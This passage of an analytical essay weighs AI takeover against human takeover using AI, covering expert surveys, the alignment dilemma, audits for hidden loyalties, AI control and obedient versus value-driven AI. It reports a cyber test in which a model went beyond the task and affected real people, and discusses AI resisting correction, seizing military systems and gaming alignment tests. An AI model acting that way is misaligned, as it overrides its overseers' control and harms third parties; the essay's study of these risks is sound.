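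More recent surveys have asked about political power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* found that democratic backsliding was a top concern, along with AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts saw a 5 percent chance of five or more of the ten largest economies being authoritarian by 2040. That outcome is much less extreme than one person permanently ruling the world. Some forecasters with higher estimates argued that rapid AI progress would improve the tools of surveillance and repression.

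### A vote for more work on human takeover

The clearest sign of a shift in priorities towards human takeover comes from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees whether the field should devote more or fewer resources to each of several problems. Attendees answered on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly.

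Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73 percent) wanted more or many more resources for work on human takeover using AI, and the average rating was +0.78. The average for misaligned AI takeover was −0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources. That preference came almost entirely from people who expected AI to be able to do over 90 percent of jobs only after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, perhaps because they saw less time left to solve alignment.

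One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared certain ideas, and had then given them widely read memos by prominent members of the same group, some of which argued for more work on human takeover. The critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another critic thought the results averaged in the views of too many people who weren't really leaders, and wanted more of the consensus's strongest critics to attend.

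An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Disagreements about how the field should spend its resources were also part of the reason for the survey. The organiser accepted that the memos could have had some influence but thought the critic had exaggerated it. This is a reasonable defence of the result as a description of the people at the summit, but it doesn't make them representative of the whole field.

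The question's wording is a separate problem. Two people might both want to move a little effort from AI takeover to human takeover, but one assumes a fixed budget and answers +1 for human takeover and −1 for AI takeover, while the other expects the budget to grow and answers +1 and 0. So the average for AI takeover could be negative because of how some people read the question. The high score for human takeover is harder to explain this way.

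Even that score is about what to do next, not which outcome is worse. One respondent focused on which problems seemed most neglected, and another thought human takeover might be easier to explain to politicians and the public. Both could believe, without contradiction, that an AI takeover would be far worse.

### Should people's preferences affect the ranking?

People's preferences matter partly because their judgments may be evidence of which outcome is worse. The Condorcet jury theorem shows how strong this evidence could be. If 1,000 people each have a 55 percent chance of judging correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 99.9 percent of the time. But if each has a 45 percent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often.

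People's judgments about the end of the world are unlikely to be independent of one another. In Schubert and colleagues' British sample, a short reminder about the future more than doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. If a few sentences can shift so many people the same way, the majority view may depend on who wrote the question. Answers after the reminder are probably better evidence, since people had considered something relevant that they might otherwise have missed. But a pollster could just as easily remind them that the future might be miserable.

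People are good judges of whether they would rather live under constant surveillance or accept some risk of death, but they have no special insight into whether an AI civilisation in another galaxy would be happy. On a person-affecting view, the first question is a large part of what matters.

A different reason to listen to people is that they have a right to a say in what happens to them, even if they judge badly. A patient can refuse an operation for poor reasons, and the surgeon still has to respect the refusal. This right makes the polls a serious reason not to gamble with everyone's future without asking them. But people get no say in either takeover, so the right alone doesn't make one worse than the other.

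Counting votes can also hide how much each person has to lose. Suppose 60 percent of people would each be 1 unit better off under a dictator than under an AI, while the other 40 percent, who belong to groups the dictator hates, would each be 5 units worse off. A majority would choose the dictator, even though for every 100 people the total gain would be 60 units and the total loss 200.

Most of those affected can't vote, including animals, future people and any conscious AIs. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, asked whether aligning AI with humans would avoid moral catastrophes for animals and digital minds. One commenter argued that even a well-designed way of combining human preferences would favour humans over other species. Others hoped AI would make cheap animal-free meat, so people could stop harming animals without having to care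 more about them.

Digital minds might do even worse. AI suffering came last by a clear margin among the 16 concerns in the Clearer Thinking study, but 57 percent of Field's experts agreed that some present or future AIs may have welfare we should care about. If they are right, a ranking based on public opinion would leave out AI suffering, which could be most of the suffering under either kind of ruler.

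Preferences can also change after a takeover. If MacAskill is right that people in a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, a poll showing 99 percent approval would be better evidence of the ruler's powers of persuasion than of how good the regime is. The same would be true if an AI had taught people to love it. Preferences that people form before a takeover, without the ruler's influence, deserve much more weight.

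A majority can't make torture good, but a moral realist still has reason to look at polls, because other people's considered judgments are one of the few sources of evidence about what is good. A subjectivist can't ignore preferences either, but under subjectivism each person has their own ranking, and counting how many people hold each ranking doesn't produce a single answer.

It seems reasonable to treat people's preferences as modest evidence. Suppose you are 60 percent confident that human takeover is less bad, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and then most people in a careful survey that describes both outcomes fairly agree with you. If you think this result is 1.5 times as likely when you are right as when you are wrong, your odds rise to 2.25 to 1, or about 69 percent confidence. Existing polls didn't include this question, so they are much weaker evidence. If their results were only 1.1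 times as likely when you are right, your confidence would rise to about 62 percent.

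## Which risk should alignment work put first?

Alignment research may make an AI takeover less likely but also give a would-be dictator a more dependable tool. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this conflict the AGI alignment dilemma. People deciding what to fund or work on need to know how serious it is.

### How alignment could help a dictator

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the philosopher Simon Friederich, who thinks the danger follows from the definition of alignment, since an aligned AI would help its operators even if they wanted to dominate everyone else. They think he draws this conclusion too quickly. An AI can be aligned to a large group or a small one, and people outside the group have the most reason to fear it. If the group included every being whose interests matter, nobody would be outside it.

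The methods companies use to align AI would also work for bad goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company could choose raters who reward loyalty to its chief executive. In constitutional AI, a language model gives the feedback instead, and "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that this could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns of activity into its network, and can make the model either more honest or more dishonest.

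These methods require different kinds of access. Anyone who can talk to a model can try a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around its safeguards. Retraining it with feedback requires permission to fine-tune it, and representation engineering requires access to its internal workings. So if a model's weights are secret, the people best placed to redirect it are its developers, anyone who can coerce them, and anyone who steals the weights.

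Corrigibility causes a similar problem, because people who can correct an AI's goals can also replace them with worse ones. Robustness research seems safer because it gives nobody a new way to choose an AI's goals. It aims to keep the AI's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and against hostile prompts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend robustness, good governance and *AI control*, which uses monitoring and restrictions to prevent harm even from a misaligned AI.

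Even these technical methods could have drawbacks. A robust AI with bad goals would be harder to fix, and a plotter who could control a misaligned AI without other people's help would no longer need an aligned one.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that their conclusion is speculative and that they examined only a few techniques. Even without extra alignment research, companies will make AI fairly obedient because customers want it to follow instructions. Safety researchers may therefore add little to the obedience that a dictator needs for everyday tasks.

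But a coup requires more than everyday obedience, because the plotter has to trust the AI just when it would gain most from betrayal. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that people might be less willing to attempt a coup if they feared the AI would turn on them. Alignment research that removed this fear would also remove a deterrent to coups.

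### When preventing one takeover causes the other

For this calculation, let a future without a takeover be worth 1, instead of the 0.4 used so far. A human takeover is worth H and an AI takeover is worth 0. If people prevent a human takeover, AI might still take over later. Let *s* be the share of prevented human takeovers that become AI takeovers. The average result of prevention is then worth 1 − s, so it helps only if

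s < 1 − H.

Preventing an AI takeover can backfire as well, if the AI becomes obedient and a usurper then uses it. Let *r* be the share of prevented AI takeovers that become human ones. The average result is worth (1 − r) + rH, which is better than an AI takeover only if r(1 − H) < 1. This always holds if H is positive. If H is negative, it requires

r < 1/(1 − H).

| Value of human takeover (H) | Preventing human takeover helps if *s* is below | Preventing AI takeover helps if *r* is below |
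| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10% | No limit |
| 0.3 | 70% | No limit |
| −1 | No limit | 50% |
| −9 | No limit | 10% |

Work to prevent one kind of takeover can backfire in this way only if that kind is the milder one. People who think most usurpers would govern quite well should therefore check whether preventing coups makes AI takeover more likely. If they instead give a lot of weight to the chance of a sadistic ruler, they should worry about who will control the AI that alignment researchers make obedient.

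If an AI takeover has some value A, the limits become (1 − H)/(1 − A) for *s* and (1 − A)/(1 − H) for *r*. Christiano guesses that unaligned AI would recover a quarter of the lost value. That makes A 0.25 and raises the 10 percent in the table to about 13 percent.

The 10 percent limit came up in the online discussion of Forethought's coup study. Davidson had argued that even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, there would be a strong case for working to prevent coups because so few people do. A critic replied that a coup might end the race to build AI, and with it most of the risk of AI takeover. By that reasoning, anyone who put the risk above 10 percent should welcome a coup, since it would replace a greater than 10 percent chance of losing everything with a certain loss of 10 percent.

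The critic's arithmetic is right, but *s* is probably lower than the overall risk of AI takeover because, as Finnveden pointed out, coups that leave a human in charge happen mostly in worlds where the AI was loyal anyway. Coup attempts can also hand power to a misaligned AI. Suppose again that a coup leader has a 60 percent chance of keeping control from the AI. With H at 0.9, the attempt is worth 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If people prevent the attempt, and AI still takes over in every case where it would have betrayed the leader, the result is worth 0.6. Preventing an attempt is better whenever *s* is below 46 percent, and here it is 40 percent.

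The critic could still be right if a coup would stop other countries from building misaligned AI. Preventing the coup might then lead to an AI takeover, even if the plotter's own AI was loyal. So a lot depends on whether a coup in one country would end the international AI race or intensify it.

### How much does neglect matter?

Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people who work on the risk of extreme power concentration through AI, and even fewer who do so full time. As of September 2025, the only public grant round she knew of for this work was worth $4 million. 80,000 Hours still ranks AI takeover as the most pressing problem, but it also ranks extreme power concentration among the most pressing.

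A rough formula shows how neglect affects the comparison. If each new person achieves less as a field grows, the gain from adding one is about

P × V × k/N,

where P is the chance of the takeover, V is the average value saved by preventing it, N is the number of people already working on it and k measures how readily the problem responds to more work. Suppose that k is the same for both problems, that 1,000 people work on misalignment and 50 on human takeover, and that no prevented AI takeovers become human ones. The other numbers are invented too:

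| Work against | P | V | N | Gain from one more person, divided by k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 10% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| Human takeover, H = 0.9, s = 0 | 5% | 0.10 | 50 | 0.0001 |
| Human takeover, H = 0.9, s = 15% | 5% | −0.05 | 50 | −0.00005 |
| Human takeover, H = 0.3, s = 15% | 5% | 0.55 | 50 | 0.00055 |

The second row supports Davidson. In that row, a human takeover is half as likely as an AI takeover and a tenth as bad, but an extra person does as much good working on either because so few people work on human takeover. The third row supports the critic, because if preventing coups does harm on average, a shortage of people doing it is no reason to add more. In the fourth row, human takeover is much worse, and an extra person does more than five times as much good working on it as on misalignment.

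Replacing the two-to-one ratio with the ratio of about four to one from the 2020 survey of researchers would halve the gains from work on human takeover but wouldn't change the order in the last row.

Estimating k is harder. Hadshar thinks prevention should have broad support, since almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now, would lose out if a small group seized control. But automation might concentrate power no matter what anyone did, and people in high positions could remove safeguards that got in their way.

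Work on this risk can also make it worse. Publishing detailed plans for a coup might inspire someone to attempt one, and people who expect their rivals to seize power might try to seize it first. Hadshar therefore thinks that, for now, most people should keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, unless they are well placed to help. This is a reason to doubt that both the fiftieth and the five-hundredth person to join this work could find something useful to do, even though most respondents at the Summit on Existential Security wanted the field to put more resources into preventing human takeover.

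### How far is misalignment under control?

If alignment researchers had nearly solved their problem, the argument for moving people to work on the risk of human takeover would be stronger. Some of the best public evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. It also gives a low rating to the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would presumably include a secret loyalty. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, says the company raised its overall risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

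METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July 2026, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing.

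AI's limited capability is a poor long-term safeguard because companies are trying to make AI more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

The models' conduct isn't reassuring either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the rate doesn't show how it behaves in ordinary use.

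There is also no agreed way to measure the danger. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training makes models safer or just teaches them to do well on alignment tests. She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety.

So misalignment is far from solved, which weakens the case for moving alignment researchers to other work. The risk of misalignment may also deter some people who would use AI to seize power, at least for now, but not those who overestimate their AI's loyalty.

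### Which safeguards work against both?

The main options differ in which risk they lower and which they might raise:

| Work | Risk it lowers | Risk it may raise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Both | Human takeover, if plotters use audits to check their own AI |
| AI that refuses unlawful seizures of power | Human takeover | AI takeover, if the AI starts resisting correction |
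| Published rules for AI behaviour | Mostly human takeover | Either, if people trust rules that the AI doesn't follow |
| Pure obedience | AI takeover | Human takeover |
| AI with good values of its own | Human takeover | AI takeover |
| Slower development | Both | Human takeover, if one government or company controls the pace |

Audits can help against both risks because an auditor looking for loyalty to a chief executive might also find a goal that nobody intended. Hadshar argues that audits make it harder for people or AIs to tamper with an AI's objectives. But a plotter could also use a good audit to make sure an AI army would obey. To limit this, companies could let outside auditors examine every powerful model, including those that only executives can use. Audits would also have to improve, since even the best tool in *AuditBench* missed many planted behaviours.

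Soldiers might once have disobeyed a president who tried to seize power, and AI trained to refuse unlawful orders could provide the same check. But a president who controls the legislature might make the takeover legal, as Hitler did with the Enabling Act of 1933. So the AI would also need rules against helping anyone cancel elections or disable the courts, even if the law allowed it.

A company would also have to stop its staff from training these refusals away. Companies sometimes make "helpful-only" versions of models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. A commenter on the coup study asked why these versions need to exist, and someone replied that companies could make them only for particular tests and delete them afterwards.

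Whether an AI that refuses orders is a step towards AI takeover depends on what it does next. If it declines to send robots to parliament and reports the order, people still decide what happens. If it locks the president out of the army's computers, it has taken control of the army, and it might be wrong about there being a coup. So it seems safer to train AI to refuse and report than to train it to fight back. Even the ability to refuse would give AI great power if it ran the whole government, because it could bring the country to a halt by refusing to work.

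Published rules would let outsiders see whose orders come first. In Forethought's example of the robot army, a reader could notice that no rule covers conflicts between the law and the head of state. Hadshar suggests that testers also look for ways AI could follow the rules and still help someone seize power. Auditors looking for misalignment could also compare the AI's behaviour with the rules. But a company could publish good rules and secretly train its AI to break them, so publication is much more useful alongside audits.

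### Should AI be obedient or good?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish two ways for an AI to be aligned with a group. Under *static* alignment, the AI shares the group's current goals but might keep them when the group changes its mind. Under *dynamic* alignment, its goals change with the group's. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a usurper, who will need to give new orders as a plan unfolds. Static alignment can turn into misalignment if people's wishes change and the AI's goals don't. An AI trained to follow any instruction is closer to the dynamic kind, and one with firm moral values of its own is closer to the static kind.

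In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill lists actions that might improve the future if humanity survives, and argues for more attention to AI's own values. Leaders will probably rely on AI for advice, and an adviser with good character might talk a president out of a terrible decision that a yes-man would help carry out. If AI took over anyway, an AI with good values might still leave people in charge of a flourishing Earth and use resources elsewhere for something worthwhile.

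MacAskill would like AI to be uncertain about morality and want to do whatever is actually good. He thinks developers are more likely to succeed at this than at writing down the right values, because an AI that reasons well could correct some of its own mistakes. But he doubts that companies will build such an AI. They want predictable models that don't say controversial things, and they fear losing control of models that might reason their way to unexpected conclusions. He accepts that there may be a major tradeoff between good values and corrigibility.

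In the coup discussion, one participant preferred obedient AI because people can adjust it, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values might never let anyone fix them. Such an AI might start by taking over, since many people would always disagree with its values. Another participant replied that companies already teach models some values by training them to refuse to help build bombs. More capable models will have to resist cleverer attempts at misuse, so this training will probably shape their values more and more.

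Invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose obedient AI has a 10 percent chance of leading to a human takeover and a 2 percent chance of leading to an AI takeover, and that these chances are reversed for AI with its own values. If H is 0.3 and an AI takeover is worth 0, the expected losses are:

Obedient AI: 0.10 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.09

AI with its own values: 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.114

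Obedience is better here. But if training in good values raised the value of an AI takeover to 0.4, the second loss would fall to 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.074, and good values would become the better choice. The result could change again if the training went slightly wrong and produced one of Tomasik's near misses.

Developers could also combine the two by training AI to follow most instructions and accept correction, but never to help anyone seize power. Several independent people would have to approve any change to that rule. This would keep much of the benefit of obedience, that people can repair mistakes, while blocking the orders a usurper needs most. It would fail if the approvers conspired or if the president could replace them.

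### Would slowing down help?

Companies and governments that are racing to build AI have less time to check whether an AI is misaligned or whether someone has tampered with it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore think that slowing the race could be a "uniform improvement", their term for a measure that lowers one risk without raising the other. They say the same of mandatory outside risk assessments, and they expect governance to involve fewer tradeoffs than technical alignment work.

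In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for AI development to slow down but not stop. He argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put independent evaluators inside companies and limit how fast AI improves itself. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

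Evaluators inside a company could notice both secret loyalties and misalignment, so this part of the plan should reduce both risks. The power to block training is less clearly safe, because a president could use it to shut down companies that refused to make their AI loyal to the government. Hadshar warns more generally that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

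*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. Anthropic could afford compliance more easily than a small rival could. If the rules drove smaller companies out, fewer people would control the most capable AI, and a human takeover would become easier. That is a reason to write the rules carefully, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake.

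Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticises Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked earlier in the autumn. He thinks it would override so much state law that it isn't clearly better than passing no bill. Overriding state law would also leave fewer independent authorities able to act if the federal government abused its powers.

MacAskill sees a similar danger in plans that give one country a large lead so that it can slow down and be careful. That country might become so powerful that nobody could stop it from turning autocratic. He prefers plans that divide power among several companies in the leading country, among a coalition of democracies, or within a global project. A country that expects to win the race has a reason to share, because a certain 80 percent of very large gains is better than an 80 percent chance of getting them all.

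MacAskill also suggests that major new laws should expire unless legislators renew them, which would help if emergency powers over AI outlasted the emergency. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, but laws about AI would need a much shorter limit because the technology changes so quickly. Expiry dates protect people only while their legislature still works, since a ruler who had already taken over could ignore them.

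### Which work should come first?

One argument for putting misalignment first is that even a successful coup may end with AI in charge if nobody knows how to align it. The METR review also suggests that the present safety of AI depends on limits that may soon disappear. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover. Legislators, judges, journalists and soldiers can help prevent a coup, but few people other than alignment researchers can find out why a model has the wrong goals.

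This argument is stronger for someone who thinks one ruler might govern well, and MacAskill gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Suppose a great future requires society to get five separate decisions right. If different people make the decisions and each has a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance of getting all five right is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. A single person with a 50 percent chance of getting everything right would do better. But MacAskill is discussing responsible leaders, and he warns against seeking power on the grounds that you would be one. A usurper would probably be much less likely to get everything right, and nobody could overrule them.

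The best argument for putting power concentration first is that safeguards such as published rules and independent audits have to exist before they are needed. It is too late to ask for them once a president has a loyal robot army. Companies already have commercial reasons to make AI obedient, but their leaders may have little reason to limit their own power over it. Human takeover might also be the worse outcome if usurpers are often cruel, or if extreme suffering deserves great weight.

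Work that lowers both risks has the advantage that people can support it without agreeing on H. Suppose better audits would cut the chance of each takeover by one percentage point. Research on pure obedience would instead cut the chance of AI takeover by 1.5 points but raise the chance of human takeover by half a point. The gains are:

Audits: 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × (1 − H) = 0.02 − 0.01H

Obedience: 0.015 × 1 − 0.005 × (1 − H) = 0.01 + 0.005H

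The work on obedience does more to prevent AI takeover, but audits do more good overall unless H is above about 0.67, meaning that the average usurper would preserve more than about two-thirds of the value of a future without a takeover.

This makes audits, outside evaluators and security against tampering good candidates for the first extra money and staff, as long as several independent groups can use the results. But a researcher with an unusually good idea for detecting or removing hostile goals could do more than a new auditor, particularly if the method didn't also make it easier for an AI's owner to give it any goals they wanted. A researcher whose best idea would mainly make AI more obedient to whoever controls it has a harder decision, and should consider who that is likely to be.
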